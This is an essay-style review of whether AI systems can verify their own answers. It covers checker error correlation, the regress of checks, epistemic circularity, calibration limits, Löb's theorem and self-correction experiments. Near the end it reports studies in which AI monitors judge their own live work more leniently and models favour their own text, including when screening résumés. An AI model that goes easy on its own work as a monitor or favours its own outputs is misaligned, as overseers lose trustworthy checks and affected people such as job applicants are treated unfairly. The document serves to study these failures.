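Generating more answers doesn't raise the success rate above 82%. Iyengar proves that if a system submits one of its accepted answers at random, its success rate on a given problem rises towards this limit. With five independent attempts in the example, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right, but the system submits a right one only 81% of the time.

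Repeating the check may help, depending on whether its errors are independent. The table gives the chance that an answer is right if several checks all accept it. In the middle column, 4 of the 40 wrong answers pass every check. Each check independently accepts an average of 8 of the other 36, so it still accepts 12 wrong answers on average.

| Checks that all accept | Independent errors | A tenth of wrong answers pass every check | Fully shared errors |
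|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 84% | 82% |

When errors are fully shared, the second and third checks add nothing because they repeat the first. In the middle column, extra checks eventually do harm, because each one wrongly rejects a tenth of the remaining right answers while the four most deceptive wrong answers always pass. After 12 checks, an accepted answer is less likely to be right than it was after one. Even when errors are independent, only about 44 of the 60 right answers pass all three checks.

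Real checkers share many errors. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of them had been accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers, and overall success hardly changed. On the science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, which raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points. The value of extra checks therefore depends on the subject.

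Shared errors are probably a bigger problem when a system checks itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context and without information about who had written each answer. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

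How far an acceptance can be trusted also depends on how often the generator is right. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten AI agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their first complete solution more than 99% of the time, often by running tests. They accepted about 90% of correct solutions and caught about 61% of wrong ones, which is not far from the worked example. But only about 52% of the solutions they accepted were correct, because most first solutions were wrong (about seven in ten, as the rates imply). An open problem could be much harder. If only 1% of proposals are right, a checker that accepts 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones will still be wrong in more than half of its acceptances.

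A very good generator creates the opposite difficulty, because most of the answers the checker rejects are right. Suppose the generator is right 99% of the time and the checker is the one in the example. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones. Only 7 of the 106 rejections, or about 7%, are real errors. A system that replaced every rejected answer would put 99 right answers at risk to repair at most 7 wrong ones. The checker could still save work if only the rejected answers went to an outside test, which would catch 7 of the 10 errors with about a tenth of the testing needed to check all 1,000.

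*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that when reasoning models recheck their steps, they mostly confirm what they had already written. This could be because errors are rare or because the model brings the same misconceptions to the recheck, so the high rate of confirmation alone doesn't show whether the rechecking is wasted.

The example assumes that the checker performs equally well whoever produces the answers, which is often false. Iyengar compared standard programming tests with a more thorough set. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those written by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. As a generator improves, its remaining mistakes tend to be harder to catch. If a system improves its answers but not its checker, the checker's acceptances may therefore become less informative.

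### The regress of checks

If every judgement needs a check, the check needs one too, and so on without end. There are three practical ways to stop.

One option is to end with a checker simple enough for people to trust. The software library that McConnell and colleagues describe has a 280-line program for finding the largest set of pairs in a network, and a 26-line program that checks its results. Another program has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. Few people could be sure the long programs are correct, but a competent programmer can read the checkers or prove them correct.

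Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, applies this to solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. As with the sudoku that can't be completed, a solver that reports there is no way has nothing to display, so Philipp requires a proof. Suppose there are two switches, x and y, and four conditions:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
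4. x is off or y is off.

If x is off, conditions 1 and 2 require y to be both on and off, so x must be on. But if x is on, conditions 3 and 4 also require y to be both on and off. The proof lists which conditions to combine at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search and can be small enough to verify formally.

AI agents wrote all of Philipp's checkers and their correctness proofs, and the work uncovered faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers that could make them accept false results. In one test, a deliberately altered checker printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof, yet it still passed formal verification because the verification didn't yet cover the printed message. Philipp extended the verification to the message, but people still have to trust several other programs and their own review of the specifications. As Philipp puts it, "A wrong specification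 can be frozen." The regress therefore stops only for questions precise enough to have a formal specification, and only if people got that specification right.

Another way to stop is to keep checking until further checks make little difference. While training DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues noticed that their checker could correctly give a flawed proof a low score while listing flaws that didn't exist. They trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and used it to improve the first. The quality of the first checker's reports, as scored by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. They stopped at two levels of checking, which is reasonable because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. On its hardest problems, the finished model checks each proof 64 times and stops if a proof passes every check.

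This approach can fail because returns also diminish when the checks share a blind spot. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines groups of eight answers that a small model gave to the same question. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. In simulations in *VStress* (2026), taking the majority of five checks instead of a single check raised accuracy from 66% to 77%, averaged over right and wrong answers, when errors were independent. When errors were correlated in the worst way, accuracy fell slightly. A system therefore can't tell from the stability of its verdicts alone whether they are correct.

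Using checkers with different blind spots helps catch more errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four such checkers, any one of which could reject an answer, reduced the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40. But each question then needed four checks, and many errors still got through.

The remaining option is to stop at outside evidence. This doesn't strictly end the regress, because an instrument can be faulty and somebody has to interpret its readings. But a faulty thermometer is unlikely to be wrong in the same way as a faulty theory of heat, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one system. Gathering outside evidence takes time and money, although a system may not need much of it. Iyengar used a small set of problems with known answers to measure how often a checker erred and how far its errors overlapped. A planning method then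 used those measurements to divide computing power between generating and checking answers to new problems. Its success rate came within 0.8 percentage points of what the best division in hindsight would have achieved. The measurements have to be repeated when the generator changes, because the same checker may accept a better generator's wrong answers more often.

These options work best together. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score the training examples for both checkers, discarded proofs with unclear automated verdicts or sent them to experts, and compared the automatic labels with expert opinion. They stopped at two levels of checking partly because outside evidence had shown that the checkers worked.

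### The standard that the argument needs

The argument that general intelligence needs self-validation starts from the premise that progress requires telling better outputs from worse ones. Taken literally, this requires only that a system pick the better output more often than chance. Outputs can't be certified as correct in the fields the argument is about, because nobody has written specifications for those fields. Never accepting an error is a much stricter standard than progress requires.

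But beating chance isn't enough when ideas build on each other. Suppose a result depends on ten earlier ones that each passed the 82% checker, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is about 13%. If each had passed three independent checks, it would be about 78%. A system that builds long chains of ideas therefore has to check them much better than chance, or be able to find the errors it accepted earlier.

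Sutton's robot can meet this need with outside evidence, as long as it knows when to test a belief. Ruthenis expects progress by thought alone, which requires judgement that improves, or at least doesn't get worse, without outside correction. This is a much stronger requirement, and showing that a system needs to do better than chance doesn't establish it.

People don't meet the strongest standards either. Voevodsky rechecked a false theorem for years and still believed it, and software reviewers reject work that their own projects had accepted. A requirement that excludes humans can't be a requirement for general intelligence. Still, people in many fields choose better ideas often enough to make progress, and they look for evidence when something seems wrong.

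People often learn from others that they should recheck their work, as Voevodsky did from Simpson, and Hayakawa and Kinoshita did from other physicists. A system working without colleagues would have to detect that need itself, so it might have to do better than most individual people in this one respect.

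## Whether a system can vouch for its own reliability

A system can judge a single answer without knowing how reliable its judgement is in general. To work unsupervised for long, it would also need grounds for believing, for instance, that nine in ten of the proofs it accepts are right. Iyengar got figures of this kind by comparing checkers' verdicts with known answers. A system without known answers would have to use its own judgement to assess that judgement.

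### Checking a source against itself

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone who isn't sure when a train leaves and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture can confirm the time only if the memory of the page is correct. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true. The copies will agree even if the report is wrong. The comparison is not quite exact, because the remembered page and the remembered time might disagree, while copies of one edition are always the same. But agreement between the two memories is weak evidence if both come from the same mistake.

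The philosopher William Alston called this kind of reasoning *epistemic circularity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives his main example, a track-record argument for the senses. You list many beliefs that you formed by looking, check them by looking again, find that nearly all were true, and conclude that sight is reliable. The argument isn't logically circular, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises, but you aren't entitled to those premises unless you already trust your eyes. Alston thought that nobody could show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without this circularity.

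Alston thought that an argument that relies on a source to show that the same source is reliable could justify its conclusion, if the source really was reliable. But a crystal-ball gazer can construct the same kind of argument, so it doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust. Lynch and Silva, in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that Alston was right to find this troubling.

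Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is accurate, though she has no evidence that it is. Each day she reads the gauge, believes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and notes that the gauge was right. After ten days of this, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A gauge stuck on "full" would have had the same perfect record. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects to "no-lose" investigations like this one, which can support a claim but can never count against it. Similarly, a language model that graded its answers against those same answers would score 100% even if they were wrong.

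Stewart Cohen found the same difficulty in ordinary reasoning and called it the problem of easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells Cohen's example of buying a red table for his son, who worries that it may be a white table under red lights. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white with red light shining on it. Each step seems fine, but he would have reached the same conclusion if the table had been white under red light. Cohen argued that any theory permits this kind of reasoning if it lets a source provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable.

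One could also simply ask a source whether it is reliable. Unlike Roxanne's method, this can give an unfavourable result. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calculates what a favourable answer is worth on an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor meets an islander, A, who is equally likely to be either, so A's answers have a 75% chance of being right. If A calls another islander a knight, and that islander was also equally likely to be either, the visitor should be 75% confident that it is true. If A claims to be a knight, the visitor should be only 67% confident. A knight always makes that claim and a fool makes it half the time, so the probability is

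(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

The claim is still some evidence, because the probability was 1/2 before. But suppose that A might also be a knave, who always answers wrongly, and that all three kinds are equally likely. A knave would claim to be a knight too. The claim then raises the chance that A is a knight from 33% to 40%, but it raises the chance that A is a knave by the same amount, so the expected accuracy of A's answers stays at 50%.

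### Outside checks need trust too

A defender of internal checks can reply that outside checks have the same defect. Roxanne could compare her gauge with the meter on a petrol pump, but she would have to trust the pump. This is the regress of checks again, which ancient sceptics knew as the problem of the criterion. If you may trust a source only after showing that it is reliable, and can show that only by using a source you already trust, you will eventually run out of new sources and have to argue in a circle. This rule would exclude thermometers and proof assistants as well as introspection.

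The reply is correct, so circularity alone can't explain why internal checks are worse. A check's value depends more on whether its result would be different if the source were faulty. If Roxanne's gauge is stuck on "full", she will notice when the pump puts forty litres into a supposedly full tank. She doesn't need proof that the pump is accurate, as long as it is unlikely to share the gauge's fault.

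Some internal checks can expose a fault. Cohen considers using his colour vision to test itself. If objects kept appearing to change colour, he would have reason to distrust his eyes, so the stability of the colours he sees is some evidence that his eyes are reliable. But if red things always looked green to him, the test would never reveal it.

Philosophers have proposed several other ways to stop the regress. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid took it as a first principle, known directly through common sense, that our faculties are reliable. But nothing except common sense supports our trust in common sense. Crispin Wright argues that we are entitled to rely on our faculties without evidence, because nobody can investigate anything without taking something for granted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes trust practical but gives no reason to think it is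 correct. Others hold that the only fault of circular arguments is that they can't persuade people who already doubt the conclusion. That doesn't explain why Roxanne's argument looks worthless even though nobody doubts the gauge.

*Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why one shouldn't be able to use a legitimate method to certify itself. Barnett suggests that this may be acceptable for a person's own faculties but not for outside sources. You need a reason to trust a gauge, but perhaps you may rely on your own reasoning without such a reason, and then use that reasoning to examine itself. Even if Barnett is right, this helps an AI system more than it helps its users. To them, the system is an outside source like the gauge, so they need evidence of how often it is right.

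### Two worlds that look the same

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) states the problem statistically, for a model that reports its confidence in each answer. At any confidence level, the *calibration gap* is the difference between that confidence and the share of answers at that level that are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of this gap over all answers. If a model reports 80% confidence in every answer, its ECE is 0 when 80% of its answers are right and 0.4 when only 40% are.

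Wang proves that no method can reliably estimate the ECE without labels. With these numbers, the proof goes as follows:

1. Imagine two worlds with the same questions and the same model, which gives the same answers with the same 80% confidence. In world A, 80% of the answers are right. In world B, the facts are different and only 40% are right.
2. A label-free method can use the questions, the answers, the confidence scores and anything else the model produces, such as second opinions or explanations. All of these are identical in the two worlds.
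3. The method therefore gives the same estimate, v, in both.
4. The true values are 0 and 0.4. The distance from v to 0 and the distance from v to 0.4 add up to at least 0.4, so v is wrong by at least 0.2 in one of the worlds.

More questions or more computing power won't help, because the two worlds still look identical. Wang's version uses a gap of 1 and concludes that the error can be at least 1/2. This is too high in general, since adding 1 to any positive confidence would put accuracy above 100%, but the argument works with a smaller gap. For a model whose average confidence is 90%, comparing a world where it is perfectly calibrated with one where all its answers are wrong gives an error of at least 0.45 in one of them.

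Wang also tested three models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models' confidence correlated with correctness, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.95. Its correlation with the size of the calibration gap was weaker, between 0.39 and 0.53, and wasn't statistically significant for two of the three models. These findings are compatible because a model can be right more often when it is 90% confident than when it is 60% confident, and still be 20 points overconfident both times.

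This is only modest support for the theorem. A correlation of 0.39 isn't close to zero, and Wang calculated the correlations across groups of answers with similar confidence, sometimes using very few groups. One of the detailed MMLU results, a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, is what three groups would give. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how strong the correlation will be for any particular model.

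### A judge that knows something

Wang applies the theorem to any language model that judges other models' answers, however capable it is. This is correct as a worst-case result, because the judge gives the same verdicts in both worlds and so must often be wrong in at least one of them. But a judge's knowledge may be closely related to the truth, and if people know how closely, they can rule out some of the worlds.

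Suppose people know that a judge answers at least 95% of a set of questions correctly, and that each question has one right answer. On the questions the judge gets right, the model is right if and only if it agrees with the judge. The model's accuracy can therefore differ from its rate of agreement with the judge by at most five percentage points. If the two agree on 78% of the questions, the model is right on between 73% and 83% of them. This rules out world B without any new labels.

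Wang's statement that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information" about calibration is therefore too strong. The theorem does establish that the 95% needs some basis, such as labels on earlier questions together with an assumption that the new questions are similar. Wang points out that a monitor trained on one kind of question can't detect miscalibration on another kind without labels for that kind. A model judging itself has the same limitation. Its training may have given it a good estimate of its own accuracy, but without new labels or an assumption that its training still applies, it can't check whether that estimate is right.

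Labeled answers can show whether a model's confidence is justified, but a more accurate model needs more of them. If a model makes one error in 1,000 answers, a sample of 100 will probably contain no errors, so it will reveal little about whether the model is slightly overconfident. Wang estimates that the number of labels needed to detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate is roughly one divided by that rate, or 1,000 here. Choosing which answers to label makes the process more efficient. With 2,000 chosen labels on MMLU, Wang's estimates of the expected calibration error were off by less than 0.01 for all three models. A system could choose the answers itself, as long as something outside it supplied the labels.

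### Why a formal system can't endorse all its proofs

A related limit applies to formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

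Martin Löb published a more general result in 1955. For a system to endorse its own proofs of a statement P, it would have to prove "if P is provable, then P", where "provable" means provable in that same system. Löb's theorem states that it can prove this only if it can also prove P. The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
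3. If S were provable, the system could prove "if S is provable, then P", because that is what S amounts to. It could also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. From these two results it could prove P. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
4. Together with step 1, this gives "if S is provable, then P".
5. But that is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S.
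6. By checking that proof, it proves that S is provable.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give P.

If a system endorsed all its proofs, it would prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P, including 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows as a special case. Since 0 = 1 is false, "0 = 1 isn't provable" is equivalent to "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". A consistent system can't prove the latter, so it can't prove its own consistency.

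Once a system has proved a particular statement P, it can easily prove "if P is provable, then P", but it can't prove in advance that everything it proves will be true. A stronger system can prove this about the first system, but not about itself. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

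### Agents that approve their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same formal system. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, or it would have little need for a faster one. But it knows the successor will prove each action safe before taking it.

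To approve the successor, the agent has to infer "this action is safe" from "there is a proof that this action is safe", even for actions it hasn't yet examined. That requires a general endorsement of proofs in its own formal system, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does, and it has the same difficulty trusting its own future decisions. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, if its own system can prove the weaker one sound. But that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

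The obstacle arises only if the agent requires proof. Engineers replace software with new versions that they have tested but haven't proved correct, and people trust their future selves without proof. An agent that accepted good evidence in place of proof would avoid this obstacle, but it would need some account of when such trust is reasonable.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities day by day. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market where simple programs bet on the statements. The algorithm sets the prices so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

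The algorithm has a property called *self-trust*. Roughly, assuming that it will later be more than 90% confident in a statement, it already gives that statement a probability of at least about 90%. This is a probabilistic version of the endorsement that Löb's theorem forbids, and it doesn't lead to a contradiction. The algorithm also becomes almost certain that no proof of under, say, a million symbols derives a contradiction in its underlying formal system, even though its confidence that there is no contradiction at all never reaches 100%.

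These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also needs a theorem prover to keep adding newly proved statements each day, which determine which bets pay off. The result shows that a system can consistently trust its future judgement while these proofs keep arriving, but not that it could do so without them or on questions that no theorem prover can answer.

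### Certifying one's own generality

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no system can certify that it is generally intelligent. The paper defines generality relative to a range of tasks, how often each occurs, how they are scored, and a budget of time and other resources. A general agent must do well on most of the tasks, learn new ones quickly, carry skills from one task to another, cope with small changes, and meet several other conditions, including calibration.

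The argument uses Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, an agent might first run another program, Q, and start behaving intelligently only when Q halts. The agent is general only if Q halts, so a certifier that was right about every such agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

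This reasoning fits poorly with Majumdar's definition, because Rice's theorem is about programs without resource limits. If the budget allows one hour, a certifier can run Q for an hour and see whether it halts. The problem might still be undecidable if there were infinitely many tasks and the budget grew with their size, but showing that would need a further argument, and Majumdar's proof applies Rice's theorem directly.

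Even without a budget, the theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every agent, and a system assessing itself has to be right only about itself. If the system is general, a program that always prints "yes" gives the correct answer, but that answer is worthless as evidence because a system that wasn't general could run the same program. The difficulty is having good grounds for the answer, as it was for Roxanne, and undecidability adds little to that difficulty.

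The limit applies equally to outside evaluators, because Rice's theorem covers any computable certifier. Another of Majumdar's theorems is that no evaluator who watches an agent attempt a finite number of tasks can give the right verdict for every possible mix of tasks. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, for example, no fixed number of tests can reliably distinguish every failure rate just below 5% from every rate just above it. But a hundred tests will usually distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 20%, which is enough for many decisions.

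This theorem is about the limits of outside observers, so it doesn't support Majumdar's conclusion that judgements of generality are "necessarily external". If outsiders have an advantage, it is that they can supply labels the system lacks and may make different mistakes.

Majumdar is more convincing in insisting that a claim of generality has to specify the tasks. Suppose a system fails on 2% of its current tasks, and people then start giving it a new kind of task that makes up 4% of its work and that it always gets wrong. Its failure rate rises to almost 6%, above a 5% limit. Neither the system nor an outside evaluator could rule out such a change from the system's past record alone.

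Majumdar also concludes that *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system repeatedly builds better versions of itself, is "ill-posed" if it depends on the system certifying its own generality. But a system could improve without certifying its generality, by testing each new version on tasks whose outcomes it can observe and keeping the version that does better.

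## How well language models judge their own answers

A model can't establish its own reliability without labels, but researchers with an answer key can measure it. They keep the key from the model, ask the model to judge its own answers, then compare its judgments with the key.

### Revising an answer

In Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell by about a point when it revised its answers unaided. A fall that small can hide larger movements in both directions, because a model may spoil some right answers while repairing some wrong ones. Yang and colleagues, whose 2025 work *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reviews, measure these two tendencies separately. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

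(1 − a)c − ah

At GPT-3.5's starting accuracy of about 76%, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about three to one. If the model spoils 5% of its right answers when it revises, it has to correct about 16% of its wrong ones to break even. A model that starts at 95% accuracy would have to correct 95% of its wrong answers. More accurate models therefore have less to gain from revising every answer, even if their judgement is no worse.

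*One axis no brake* explains why it is hard to write a rule that blocks harmful revisions. On questions with one right answer, a revision does harm only if the first answer was right, so deciding which revisions to block means knowing which first answers were right. The paper measures this knowledge by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect knowledge gives 1. Across six model families, AUROC ranged from about 0.64 to 0.89. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off midway between them would sort about 60% of answers correctly at the low end of that range and about 81% at the high end.

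The researchers also strengthened or weakened the models' internal signal associated with being correct. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but helpful and harmful revisions became more or less frequent together.

By September 2026 the general view of self-correction had become more qualified. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* accepts that even large models may fail to revise wrong reasoning without reliable outside feedback, but attributes the failures to particular models, prompts and tasks rather than to a universal inability. That fits the results of Stav and colleagues, which varied by task.

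The survey also uses a rough analogy, rather than measurements, to explain why long solutions are hard to repair. Each step builds on the last, so an early error can shrink or grow as the solution continues. After ten steps, an error that shrank by a fifth at each step would be about a tenth of its original size, while one that grew by a fifth would be about six times its original size. Later steps also tend to agree with the mistaken one, so the argument looks consistent when the model rereads it.

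Many researchers expected self-correction to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this difference doesn't matter to the extent that language models answer by approximate retrieval. A model that recalls something resembling a solution may also recall something resembling a verdict, and neither need be easier to recall. Retrieval explains less about current models, since when OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, it can't have retrieved a proof nobody had written. But the objection doesn't depend entirely on retrieval, because a model may be bad at checking even when checking takes fewer steps than solving. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to produce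 better answers didn't bring a matching improvement in its ability to verify them, even on the same task.

### Choosing among eight attempts

A model can also try a problem several times and pick its best attempt. Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The answers are whole numbers, so grading is exact. Jain sampled eight solutions to each problem and had the model choose one. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini were:

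| How the final answer was chosen | Problems right, out of 86 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at random | About 30 | About 35% |
| The model's own choice | 36 | 41.9% |
| A perfect choice | 47 | 54.7% |

The first row is inferred from Jain's report that the model recovered 36% of its "headroom". If headroom means the possible gain over a single attempt, a single attempt must be right about 35% of the time, and the model's judgement let it solve about 6 more problems out of a possible 17. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%.

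These figures are better than the word "cliff" suggests. On the 47 problems where GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer available, it chose one 77% of the time, while a random choice would be right about 63% of the time. The size of the gap between the model and a perfect judge is more informative than its existence, since any imperfect judge will fall short. Here, a training method that relied on the model's own choices would reward a wrong answer on 11 problems the model had solved.

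Taking the most common answer didn't solve the selection problem. Jain attributes this to the diversity of the answers. If eight attempts give six or seven different numbers, the right one may appear only once, and too few answers repeat for a vote to be useful.

Jain also tried outside checkers. A stronger model from another company raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the generator's own choice, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, that is a net gain of three and a net loss of two. Three coin tosses all come up the same way a quarter of the time, so these differences could easily be chance. Jain concludes that an outside checker helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. This is plausible for a language model giving its opinion of a solution, but not for all outside checkers. A proof assistant can't solve competition problems by itself, yet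 it can reliably reject a faulty formal proof, and Jain recommends formal verification for that reason.

The claim that the gap widens as models improve has even less support. Jain compares two models, and the stronger generator has the larger absolute gap. But the models come from different companies, so we can't tell whether capability caused the difference. Both are among their companies' smaller, cheaper models, so the experiment is weak evidence about the largest ones. It also doesn't cover work where a model can test its attempts by running them, such as programming.

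Jain calls the gap a "structural ceiling" on self-improvement by a single model, but part of it may come from how researchers ask models to judge answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also uses eight candidates, but has models compare them two at a time on several aspects. In the paper's self-verification experiments, this method selected better answers than the alternatives tested. Its advantage was clearest on harder material, including chess, expert-level questions and a mathematics competition more difficult than the AIME. Voting remained competitive on the AIME, where accuracy was already high.

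Comparing answers is probably easier than scoring them separately because it doesn't require a stable scale. A judge that scores eight solutions separately has to apply the same standard each time it gives a 7 out of 10. A judge that compares two solutions only has to find where they differ and decide which is right at that point. Comparison takes more judgements, though, since eight candidates make 28 possible pairs. It also always produces a winner, even when all eight answers are wrong, so it can't replace a check on whether any answer is good enough to release.

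### Whether the author has an advantage

People often know things about their own work that a reader doesn't, such as which steps they guessed. A language model might have a similar advantage, because its internal activity while it writes an answer could contain signs of a problem that don't appear in the text.

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, looked for such signs with Gnosis, a small network of about 5 million parameters that estimates the probability that a model's answer is right. It uses the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent each token (unit of text) as the model writes, and its *attention maps*, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Gnosis leaves the model unchanged and compresses both inputs into summaries of fixed size, so it took about 25 milliseconds however long the answer was. A separate checking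 model with 8 billion parameters took 930 milliseconds with a limit of 12,000 tokens and 2,465 milliseconds with a limit of 24,000.

On competition mathematics, Gnosis judged the answers of the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.95. A standard confidence score, computed from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, reached 0.79. The model's hidden states and attention maps therefore contained a good deal of information about correctness that the confidence score did not capture.

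Ghasemabadi and Niu also compared Gnosis with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that served as an outside judge. These are the AUROC figures for two of the models whose answers they tested:

| Task | Qwen3 4B Instruct: Gnosis | Qwen3 4B Instruct: Gemini | gpt-oss-20b: Gnosis | gpt-oss-20b: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
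| Academic knowledge | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gnosis won every comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model but lost two of three on gpt-oss-20b, the largest model in the study. Ghasemabadi and Niu's claim that it "consistently outperforms" large outside judges is therefore too strong. Both the judge and the models are also old now.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether writing an answer helps a model judge it. They trained Gnosis on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and used it to judge answers by larger models of the same family, apparently by having the small model process the larger one's text. On answers by a 4-billion-parameter model, this version had an AUROC of 0.93 for mathematics, 0.86 for trivia and 0.81 for academic knowledge. A version trained on the 4-billion-parameter model's own internal states scored 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82. Most of the useful signal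 was therefore available to a smaller model that hadn't written the answer. The remaining difference might come from privileged access, or simply from the larger size of the model that wrote the answers.

A tool like Gnosis is an internal check when it runs, but it first has to learn which internal patterns accompany right answers, presumably from answers that others have already graded.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set a much higher standard. Complete introspection, as they define it, requires that a system can recover an adequate description of the parts of itself that it is trying to improve, simulate those parts and modify them. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that some programs can obtain their own source code and simulate it, so complete introspection is possible in principle. Zhang and colleagues review experiments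 on language models and find only "quasi-introspection", with no evidence that models have complete access to their own workings. They present this finding as an assessment of current designs, because Kleene's theorem can't show what any particular model lacks.

A model could fall far short of that standard and still judge its answers well. People can usually tell a guess from a calculation without knowing anything about their neurons. A fairer test of privileged access would have two equally capable models each judge both sets of answers. If models had such access, each would judge its own answers more accurately than the other model did.

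The closest evidence is *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, which found that models judge what they have just produced less accurately than stored examples written by others. On code correctness, AUROC was 0.99 for the stored examples and 0.89 for the models' own live work, which means the share of right-and-wrong pairs that a model ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 11%. Models also showed less bias when they judged another model's output than when they judged their own, which suggests the gap isn't only due to their own mistakes being harder to spot. Telling a model that it had written something didn't produce the bias by itself. The bias seems to depend on the model having just taken the action in the same conversation, so a developer who tests a checker only on stored examples may think it is more reliable than it is.

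### Preference for one's own work

Researchers have also studied a related bias, in which models prefer their own writing to writing by people or other models. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes an early method in which a model scores summaries of the same article from one to five, and the researchers convert each pair of scores into shares. If GPT-4 gives its own summary 3.0 and one by Claude 2 2.0, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries, which raised the possibility that recognition causes the preference.

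A share of 0.6 doesn't establish bias, because GPT-4's summary might have been better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which the preference persisted after researchers accounted for quality, and extended to other models from the same family. It also notes that models might prefer their own text because it is the most familiar to them. In *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring*, models that screened job applications preferred résumés they had written to those by people or other models, even when researchers controlled for the quality of the content.

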